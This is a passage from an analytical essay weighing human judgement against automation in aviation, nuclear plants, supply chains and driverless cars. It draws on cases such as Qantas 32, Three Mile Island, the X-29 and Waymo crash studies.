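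People also use information that the automation does not have. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) lists dozens of habits that airline pilots described to NASA researchers. Pilots listen to other crews on the shared radio frequency, listen for strain in a colleague's voice and notice when the weight of the controls feels wrong, which may mean that the fuel is out of balance. A crew that hears of turbulence from an aircraft ahead can slow down before its own instruments register anything. This early warning shortens the delay in the control loop, so the crew can correct gently.

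Some pilot habits create slack. Pilots compare the time a task needs with the time available, and ask air traffic control for more time if the margin looks thin. They also choose an alternative airport in advance and decide what would make them go there. A crew can add slack where it expects trouble on a particular flight, whereas the buffer in a timetable is the same every day.

Operators can also loosen the coupling between parts. An air traffic controller who keeps aircraft circling outside a crowded sector stops a problem in one sector from spreading to the next. During the October 2025 outage of Amazon's cloud service AWS, engineers similarly limited new work so that a backlog could clear. In the cascade model of the previous section, loosening the coupling lowers $R$, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. A delay would do harm if it slowed the correction rather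 than the spread of the disturbance, so the operator has to know which of the two it will affect.

Finally, people can give up efficiency for safety by diverting a flight, shutting down a reactor or cancelling an operation. Woods calls this a sacrifice judgement. It is hard to make because the loss is certain, and if no accident follows, nobody learns whether the danger was real.

The best data on sacrifice judgements in aviation, where crews must give up efficiency for safety, are discouraging. The 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, issued by a group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers that included Woods, gives figures from audits in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstabilised, for instance because the aircraft is too fast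 or too high. In the audits, crews went around on only 3 per cent of unstabilised approaches. Another 87 per cent ended in a normal landing, and 10 per cent in a safe landing outside some limit, such as one slightly too far along the runway. Of the go-arounds, 98 per cent also exceeded a limit, so continuing may sometimes have been the sounder choice. Still, having the authority to give up efficiency does not guarantee that people will use it, especially when not using it almost always turns out well.

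### Requisite variety

The theory behind this predates both schools. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved what he called the law of requisite variety, which limits what any regulator can achieve. Variety is the number of different states something can take.

Imagine a round lake with six landing stages. A current carries the ferry past its intended stage by anything from zero to five stages, and the ferryman, who knows the current, can steer back by zero, one or two. He can cancel the three weakest currents completely. With the other three, the best he can do is to land at the same wrong stage each time, three along. Six disturbances and three responses leave two outcomes, and no cleverness will reduce them to one. In general, if different disturbances would lead to different outcomes under any single response, then

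$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

A ferryman who wants to reach the right stage every time needs six responses.

Resilience engineers argue that automated systems need people because designers give a conventional controller responses only to the disturbances they have thought of. When other disturbances occur, people can devise new responses on the spot from general knowledge.

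The law supports the first two steps better than the last. It applies to any regulator, human or not, so a machine with a large enough repertoire would satisfy it. A large repertoire is also necessary but not sufficient, because the regulator must still pick the right response in time, and people's repertoires include many wrong ones. In 1987 the organisational psychologist Karl Weick applied the law to operators, arguing that accidents happen when a technical system has more variety than the people running it, who then miss information and apply remedies that make matters worse. The inequality can also be satisfied without adding responses. A breakwater round the lake would reduce the number of currents, and the ferry company could accept passengers arriving at either of two stages.

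### Aircraft carriers and control rooms

Weick proposed making up for the shortage of variety by pooling it among people who watch and question one another, drawing on field research from the University of California, Berkeley. Perrow had doubted that an organisation could be both centralised enough to handle tight coupling and decentralised enough to handle complexity. In the 1980s, the Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts observed organisations that appeared to manage both, including the American air traffic control system and the navy's aircraft carriers, and called them high reliability organisations.

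An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets within a minute or so of each other, on a short deck crowded with fuel, weapons and running engines. Many of the sailors are very young, and a large share leave every year. The Berkeley group's *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes how, once flying starts, decisions move from a strict hierarchy to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. Several people listen on the same channels and check one another's work. La Porte and Paula Consolini found a similar shift among air traffic controllers, who gather round a colleague handling heavy traffic to watch the screen and offer suggestions.

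One reply to Perrow's dilemma is that an organisation need not be centralised and decentralised at the same time if its members know when to switch between the two.

The evidence for this reply to Perrow is weaker than the argument itself. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records, so the fieldwork cannot show which practices made the difference. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had an apparently excellent record, and reported a long series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. Perrow could also object that air traffic control is less tightly coupled than a reactor, because controllers can hold an aircraft back. The case for human judgement partly survives this objection, since people are supposed to be good at loosening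 the coupling, but the objection suggests that they can do so only if the system already has slack. Neither the navy nor American air traffic control has to compete with a cheaper rival that runs with less slack.

### Counting what pilots put right

Field studies describe how people adapt but not how often. In NASA's survey, 92 per cent of control-tower staff reported adapting in this way at least once a day, and 75 per cent said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that the written rules did not specify. These figures are self-reported, but flight records also show departures from plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent of flights fully kept to the height and route of the published arrival procedure. They add that nobody knows how many of the deviations were useful adaptations.

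Holbrook's slides contain a bolder calculation. The cockpit audits recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights, and earlier research implicated human error in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. Holbrook applied the 20 and 80 per cent figures to Boeing's worldwide totals for jets from 2007 to 2016, which were 244 million departures and 388 accidents.

| | Accident | No accident |
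|---|---|---|
| People made the difference | 310 | 48,799,922 |
| They did not | 78 | 195,199,690 |

Dividing the 48.8 million flights by the 310 accidents gives about 157,000 managed malfunctions for every accident involving human error. Holbrook calls this a thought experiment. It is meant to counter the kind of reasoning Uber used in 2016, when it concluded from the record of pilot error that fully autonomous air taxis would be the safest. Holbrook's argument is popular with pilots. ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, credits its members in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) with consistently keeping flights safe when equipment or automation goes wrong.

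The two numbers in the ratio measure different things. An accident is a severe outcome, whereas a malfunction counted as a threat if it could complicate the flight and might reduce its safety margin. The published figure does not separate failed engines from faulty minor components, and many of these flights would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. If one malfunction in 1,000 would otherwise have ended in an accident, pilots prevented about 48,800 accidents in the decade. If the true figure was one in a million, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310 in which human error played a part. The break-even rate is one in 157,000, and the data do not show whether the true rate is higher or lower. The break-even rate is low enough that pilots very probably prevent more accidents than they contribute to when the alternative is an empty cockpit. It would be higher, by an unknown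 amount, if the alternative were automation built to handle the same malfunctions.

The table also includes malfunctions that led to no accident but leaves out human errors that led to no accident, though these may be just as common. It also omits disturbances that automation dealt with before the crew needed to act.

The working group also reported that malfunctions were a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights but a factor in only 15 per cent of the accidents it reviewed. Pilots may manage nearly all malfunctions, most malfunctions may be harmless, or observers and accident investigators may have applied different standards. The figures do not show how far each of these explanations applies.

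### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, left Singapore for Sydney. The official account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). About four minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet, the pilots heard two bangs. The screen that displays faults and the procedures for handling them first showed a warning about an overheating turbine in the inner left engine, then a flood of messages about other systems.

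Oil from a cracked pipe had caught fire inside the engine. The fire separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc spun faster until it burst into three main pieces. A large fragment went through the left wing and a fuel tank, started a brief flash fire in the tank and cut the wiring in the front of the wing. Another fragment cut a bundle of wires under the fuselage, including the backup for some of the same systems. The damage was worse than regulators had predicted for this type of failure in their guidance to manufacturers, so the ATSB asked the European and American authorities to review the guidance.

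The crew flew a holding pattern east of the airport rather than landing immediately, and worked through the procedures on the screen with help from additional pilots who were on the flight deck for a training and checking exercise. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later recalled that one procedure called for moving fuel from the intact wing towards the leaking one, and that the crew decided against it. They tested how the damaged aircraft handled before landing.

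On the ground, fuel kept leaking from the left wing, and the outer left engine would not shut down. Firefighters covered the area under the wing with water and foam. The passengers left by stairs on the right side, away from the engine and the leak, and the last got off about two hours after landing. The engine ran for another hour, until firefighters pumped foam into its intake.

The crew gave themselves time, used spare capacity and, on the captain's account, rejected an instruction that did not suit the damage. But the ATSB found that they worked as a competent team and followed standard procedures, and much of their work was following checklists that a computer had selected. The extra pilots were there by luck, and no airline would count on having them.

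People had also caused the failure. Staff at the engine manufacturer, Rolls-Royce, had drilled part of the oil pipe off-centre, which left its wall too thin, and factory workers thought it acceptable not to report defects they considered minor. In March 2009, 20 months before the disc burst, an engineer there noticed the problem, which the designers had overlooked. He or she measured the nine assemblies on site and estimated how bad the problem might be in the engines already flying. The colleagues who assessed the estimate did not grasp how uncertain it was, and they allowed the parts to stay in service without the chief engineer's required approval.

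On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported the alert as a false alarm. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov's judgement relied on knowledge of strategy that was not built into the system. But he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, so we cannot know whether he alone prevented a war.

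### Rescues people remember

The Qantas 32 and Petrov cases are famous because someone made a visible decision and afterwards explained it. People rarely tell such stories about successful automatic actions. When a relay disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, or flight software limits a pilot's excessive pull on the controls, the disturbance may be over before anyone notices it.

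In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 over New York, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, and the public remembers the landing as his achievement. American investigators concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival. They also found that the aircraft's envelope protection, which stopped the nose from rising too far relative to the airflow, had helped. The working group credits envelope protection, collision avoidance and terrain warnings, along with better training and procedures, for the fall in airline accidents.

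Holbrook and colleagues begin their argument with the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised the Allies during the Second World War to armour their bombers where returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because the ones hit there had not come back. They conclude that aviation has plenty of data on human failure and hardly any on human success. *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions* (Holbrook, 2021) therefore calls for airlines and regulators to collect data on success. They are right that the 80 per cent figure comes from a biased sample, because investigators study flights that crashed. But Wald's reasoning applies equally to the unrecorded successes of machines, and a sample of heroic landings is as biased as a sample of crashes.

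A fair comparison would include every disturbance of a given kind, whatever happened next. The NASA team tried this on a small scale with 1,000 recorded flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet during descent. A learning algorithm identified conditions that tended to precede the excess speed. The team then looked for flights that showed the same conditions but stayed within the limit, and found pilots who had reset the target speed or slowed the descent early. Routine corrections therefore do leave traces in the records, but the records cannot show how those flights would have gone without the pilot. To find that out, researchers have to remove a person from the system.

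### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Commercial jets in the European Union must carry two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as present practice. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier literature, interviews, a large survey and two experiments in airliner simulators, and concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

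When one pilot flies while the other rests, nobody checks the flying pilot's decisions. In one simulator scenario, the pilot at the controls chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake stood until the resting pilot came back and the two went through the decision together. A lone pilot who suddenly falls ill also has no colleague there to notice. A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices an incapacitated pilot after 90 seconds on average, partly from signs such as sweating or illogical inputs, and by asking questions. The sensors that Rutten and colleagues examined were less reliable. The sleeping pilot is also a poor reserve, since grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The lone pilot also could not go to the toilet during a stint of two hours or more.

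The experiments supported the two-pilot rule less than the conclusion might suggest. Crews who had just ended a solo stint handled an engine fire as well as other crews, although the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Rutten and colleagues found no effect of grogginess on performance in the simulator, but they warn that few pilots took part. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems intended to support a lone pilot. Failing to show equal safety does not show greater danger, but a regulator that requires equal safety can reasonably refuse permission in either case.

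EASA lists five main areas of concern about flying without a second pilot: incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia (the grogginess after waking), cross-checks and physiological needs. All except cross-checks arise because the remaining pilot has a human body. Cross-checks concern the quality of judgement, and they consist largely of one person catching another's mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence for having two people rather than one in today's cockpits, but it does not compare people with machines.

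The international pilots' federation IFALPA draws a stronger conclusion. In a paper to the United Nations aviation body ICAO, it cites the study and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. EASA took the current cockpit design as its reference. A "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload might later justify a change, but EASA wants new equipment proven first on flights with two pilots. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency does not expect to decide on reduced crews until the end of the decade. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it is meanwhile working on specific requirements for AI in aviation.

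In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew exemptions that had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' conditions. By late October the agency's head supported looking for another way to allow such flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

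## The case that automation is the stabilising element

The first argument for automation is speed. Some systems move too fast for anyone to stabilise by hand, and in others a person who reacts late turns a small disturbance into a large one. Defenders of automation also cite accident records, which mostly improve where machines have taken over more of the work.

### Aircraft that people cannot fly unaided

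A conventional aeroplane tends to return to its course after a gust. Its tail usually has to push downwards to balance the weight of the nose, which adds drag. Since the 1970s, fighter designers have moved the weight further back, which reduces drag and makes the aircraft turn faster. The nose then swings further and further from its course unless something corrects it. The F-16, the Gripen and the Eurofighter are all unstable in this way over part of their speed range, so computers continually move their control surfaces.

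The Grumman X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992, was an extreme case. Without correction, a deviation of its nose would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Suppose a deviation $x$ grows by itself at a rate $a$, and a controller with gain $k$ corrects it after a delay $\delta$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\delta)$$

If $a\delta$ is 1 or more, no gain will make this loop settle, because a low gain cannot overtake the growth and a high one overshoots. For the X-29, $a$ was about 6 per second, so the delay had to be below about 0.17 seconds. A person needs roughly 0.2 seconds to see a movement and respond by hand, and the aircraft's controls add further delay. Anticipating the movement relaxes the limit a little but leaves almost no margin. In a laboratory task that Henry Jex and colleagues devised in the 1960s, the experimenter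 makes a display steadily more unstable until the person loses control. Skilled people typically lose control near the X-29's rate, even with nothing else to do. The X-29's computers sent up to 40 corrections a second.

The X-29 aircraft complicates the argument that optimisation destabilises. Its designers gave up natural stability for performance and relied on a fast controller to keep the aircraft stable. The controller had to run throughout the flight. It had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup, and no pilot could have flown the aircraft if all of them had failed. In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein used the X-29 to illustrate Bode's result that feedback on an unstable system must amplify disturbances more than it suppresses them. The X-29's designers could not reach the stability margins they normally required.

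Most safety-critical systems are not like this. Airliners generally keep their natural stability, and nuclear plant operators have minutes or hours for many decisions. Power grids lie in between. Before the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, operators were switching some voltage-lowering coils, called reactors, by hand.

### When the pilot feeds the swing

A pilot can also make a stable aircraft oscillate. Suppose the nose is slightly too high just before landing. The pilot pushes the stick forward, sees no response for a moment and pushes harder. The nose then drops too fast, so the pilot pulls back, again a little late. If the delay is long enough, each correction takes effect when the aircraft is already swinging back, and pushes it further the other way. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation.

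The loop formed by a pilot and an aircraft follows the same rule as the delayed heating loop, and settles only if gain times delay is below about 1.57. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the gain can be up to 5.2 per second. If the control software adds 0.2 seconds, the limit falls to 3.1 per second, and a pilot whose gain was safe before may now exceed it. Pilots tend to raise their gain when precision matters most, such as close to the runway, during aerial refuelling or once an oscillation has started.

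In October 1977 the astronaut Fred Haise was landing the space shuttle *Enterprise* in a test when it began to pitch and roll, then bounced on the runway. The swings died out when he eased off the controls. NASA later added a software filter that stabilised landings by weakening the pilot's commands when he moved the stick quickly back and forth.

Swedish Gripen fighters crashed in 1989 and 1993 with the same test pilot, who survived both times. When the pilot's commands and the computer's corrections together required the control surfaces to move faster than they could, the surfaces lagged behind. This lengthened the delay in the aircraft's response when the pilot was working hardest.

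For this reason many engineers prefer the name "aircraft-pilot coupling", which the US National Research Council used in a 1997 report. In these cases the automation added part of the delay, and the pilot supplied the gain. The swings would not have happened without both, so they are evidence that people can destabilise a fast loop, but poor evidence that the pilot was at fault.

### The beer game

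In a slower task, reaction time cannot excuse poor performance. Researchers at MIT developed the beer game to teach managers about delays. Sterman used it as an experiment in the working paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), which became a journal article in 1989.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above. Orders and deliveries take time, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar. Players on a team try to minimise their total cost, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. The public buys four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the game ends at about week 36.

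The players turned this single step into a long oscillation with an average period of 21 weeks. Stocks ran out, orders surged, and then far too much beer arrived. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. On average, teams spent ten times as much as a benchmark that Sterman calculated by simulating a simple ordering rule.

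The rule is a feedback controller. If $L$ is the sales a player expects, $S$ the stock in hand, $SL$ the beer already on order and $S'$ a target, then the week's order is

$$O = L + \alpha\,(S' - S - \beta\,SL)$$

or zero if that is negative. Here $\alpha$ is the gain, and $\beta$ is the share of the outstanding orders that the player takes into account. The best settings were $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. When Sterman fitted the rule to the 44 players, it explained about 71 per cent of the variation in their orders, and the average $\beta$ was only 0.34. Most players largely ignored beer they had already ordered.

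Suppose stock is nine cases short, deliveries take three weeks, and a manager orders two-thirds of the gap each week on top of normal sales. A manager who ignores outstanding orders will order six extra cases in each of the first three weeks. Six arrive in the fourth week, which leaves a gap of three, so the manager orders two more. That makes 20 extra cases to fill a gap of nine. One of the factory players behaved almost exactly like this, and the factory's stock peaked at 69 cases. A manager who counts outstanding orders could order all nine at once and stop, so the high gain is safe.

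After the game, players sketched what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a rise and a fall, and many blamed the customers for their losses. A manager who believes the disturbance came from outside will try to forecast it better, which does not help if the manager keeps ordering the same goods twice.

Replacing the players with a computer that followed rules fitted to their own ordering, bad habits included, cut costs by about 5 per cent because the computer did not change its orders erratically from week to week. Most of the possible saving came from better settings for the rule. This part of the comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. The rule had no more information each week than they did, but Sterman knew the whole game, including its single rise in demand, and found the settings by trying many of them on it.

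Players have difficulty even when they know the distribution of demand. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone the distribution and removed the usual operational causes, but orders still swung more widely towards the factory. However, Fu and Gonzalez found significant improvement when people played repeatedly. Some of Sterman's players also did well the first time. One factory player counted all outstanding orders and produced smaller swings than those coming from the distributor.

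Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders. He suggests that they instead lack information about their competitors' orders. An automatic ordering program with the same gap in its data would overshoot too. The experiment therefore shows that people often fail to allow for delay, and that a simple controller can allow for it if it has data on what has been ordered but not yet delivered.

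### The cooling that operators turned down

At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators overrode a safety system that was responding correctly. This decision had a large effect of its own, although Perrow treats the accident as a combination of small failures.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March, pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open. Steam and water escaped through it for more than two hours. Even after shutdown, a reactor core produces enough heat to melt if it loses its water.

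About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which delivered roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Less than three minutes later, an operator stopped one and cut the flow from the other to below 100 gallons a minute. If the crew had left the pumps alone, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the company.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the US nuclear regulator's official summary, explains why the crew thought they had too much water. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. Operators instead watched the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. As pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The crew had been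 trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control.

The valve's indicator light in the control room also misled the operators. It went out when the electric signal to open the valve ended, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light did not measure the valve's position. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. Better clues included a hot drain pipe below the valve and water collecting on the floor of the containment building, but the crew found other explanations for them or missed their significance.

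The crew were relying on a reading that now rose as the quantity they cared about fell. An automatic controller connected to that reading would have cut the cooling too. The emergency system did better because it responded to pressure, which still gave the right signal. It was also unaffected by the crew's training, which had taught them that a full pressuriser was the danger to avoid.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) named inappropriate operator action as the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, though Physics Today reported that the commission did not think the operators were entirely to blame. Mike Derivan defends them more strongly in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, arguing that the crew did as their instructors had taught them. He was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September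 1977, when a relief valve stuck open there after a very similar loss of water to the steam generators. His crew worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve, but their reactor was at only about 9 per cent of its power when the event began.

People also ended the loss of water at Three Mile Island by closing a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., which the automatic equipment was not set up to do. The accident is good evidence for protecting an emergency system from early interference, and for requiring operators to check several independent readings before they turn it down. It does not support leaving the plant to the automation, because the stuck valve and the misleading light were both part of the automatic equipment.

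### Accident rates by generation of airliner

Single accidents cannot show which arrangement is safer on average. Airliners provide a longer record, since they make tens of millions of flights a year and manufacturers have added automation in stages. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets and a few others into four generations. It counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures someone.

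| Generation | Entered service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights, latest ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic flight controls with envelope protection | 0.04 |

Too few first- and second-generation aircraft still fly to provide current figures, so theirs come from earlier decades, when all flying was more dangerous. The figures for generations 3 and 4 both run to the end of 2025, so they are easier to compare.

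Newer aircraft differ in more than automation. They have newer engines and airframes, and richer airlines may buy them sooner and train their crews better. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. It has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025.

Envelope protection should mainly prevent loss of control in flight, for example when a pilot raises the nose so far that the wings stop producing enough lift. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fatal accidents of this type were 91 per cent rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3, and generation 4 had none in the last decade. Accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway fell by 60 per cent. If general improvements cut both types by 60 per cent, something else cut the remaining loss-of-control accidents by about three-quarters, from 40 per cent of the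 generation 3 rate to 9 per cent. This calculation is rough, because better training might have reduced loss of control more than it reduced runway accidents, but it points towards the new flight controls.

The way Airbus counts also affects the result. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two crashes that flight software helped to cause in 2018 and 2019 raise the rate for the less automated group. At the 2025 pace of about 14 million flights a year, generation 3's rate implies about 20 fatal accidents in ten years, so removing those two would lower the rate by about a tenth. The analysis also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Generation 4 has so few accidents that including this one would noticeably raise its rate, though the rate would still be much lower than generation 3's.

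All of these aircraft had pilots, and the statistics omit the failures those pilots corrected, including failures of the automation. The statistics therefore cannot show how either generation of aircraft would have performed without a crew. They support automation that limits what a crew can do, but not the stronger claim that the crew is unnecessary.

### Fighters that pull themselves up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may focus on a target, lose their sense of which way is up, or faint in a tight turn when blood drains from the head. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that such crashes account for 26 per cent of F-16 losses but 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

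The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that escape path is about to touch the ground, the system takes over, performs the manoeuvre and gives control back. Its designers made it wait until almost the last possible moment so that it would not interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

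Before the air force adopted the system, testers made 103 flights in which it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

A rescue of this kind leaves better evidence than most human ones because the aircraft records its path, the pilot's inputs and the moment when the system acted. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a visit by a trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16 and could not have recovered in the seconds available. In other cases a pilot might have pulled up just in time, so the true number of lives saved may be slightly lower than the official one. The official count also comes from the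 laboratory, which helped to develop the system.

Avoiding collisions with the ground suits a machine unusually well. The ground does not move, the map is accurate, and one manoeuvre is nearly always right and interrupts the flight for a few seconds. Collision avoidance between airliners is harder because two crews have to act consistently, and the equipment usually only gives instructions. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew disregarded those instructions and followed a controller's instead.

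### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, allows a comparison between automated and human control that airliners do not, because its cars carry passengers with no driver. They share ordinary streets with human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison, and is by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and uses police-reported crashes in the same areas as its benchmark. The website Human Progress quotes figures from it showing 96 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury at intersections, 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists. Waymo's later data, to June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles and show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall. The cars were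 in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study, released in July 2026, by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of people driving in the same cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. *Rise of the machines* also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, although some critics had suspected that cautious robots would cause other drivers to run into them.

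The count of 64 depends on judgement. Companies must report very small bumps, whereas people often do not report even substantial crashes, so Teoh and colleagues read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. At the human rate, Waymo's driverless cars would have had about 200 such crashes. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded nearly 140 crashes, which is unlikely. The human rate is also an underestimate, because about half of all crashes are never reported to the police.

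Where the cars drive is a bigger limitation. The study left out freeways and covered only parts of four cities, according to Collision Repair Mag. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the data covered only about 555,000 miles, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. None of the cities in Waymo's data has much snow. The company adjusts its benchmark for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust it for the time of day.

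The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that addresses the age of the cars. Injury claims were 92 per cent rarer for Waymo than for all drivers, and 90 per cent rarer than for people in the newest cars with driver assistance. Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. The benchmark is fair for deciding whether to replace ordinary drivers with Waymo's cars, but it is much less informative about replacing an airline crew, who have long training, medical checks and a colleague watching.

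Crash rates also don't capture the risk of many cars failing together, which Waymo's cars can do because they share software and a remote support staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped in the streets, partly because they sent the remote staff so many requests for confirmation at once. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. A fleet with an excellent average record can therefore still be vulnerable to widespread failures, and several hundred million miles of mostly ordinary driving cannot establish how vulnerable it is.

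### Adding a person to a better machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the compromise of letting a machine do the work and having a person correct its mistakes. It combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The loss relative to the better of the two was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small.

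The average includes both gains and losses. People working with the AI tended to do better than people alone where people were the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and combinations did better at creating content such as text.

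Some arithmetic shows why correcting a good machine is difficult. Suppose the machine is right with probability $m$ on a yes-or-no question. A person overrules a share $f$ of its correct answers and a share $h$ of its wrong ones. The combination beats the machine only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

When a machine is 73 per cent accurate, a human supervisor must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to remove more errors than they add. At 99 per cent accuracy, the ratio rises to 99, so a supervisor who wrongly overrules one correct answer in 100 would have to catch more than 99 per cent of the machine's errors. If the supervisor's skill stays the same as the machine improves, their interventions will eventually add more errors than they remove.

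This is perhaps the strongest argument for keeping people out of routine control, but it counts every error equally. A supervisor who causes ten harmless delays and prevents one crash has made the system less accurate but safer. The experiments also mostly gave people short, separate decisions with known answers. They rarely tested whether someone can notice that conditions have moved outside what the machine's designers expected, the contribution resilience engineers value most. The AI systems tested are also several years old and were often worse than people at the time, so some of the gains may since have turned into losses.

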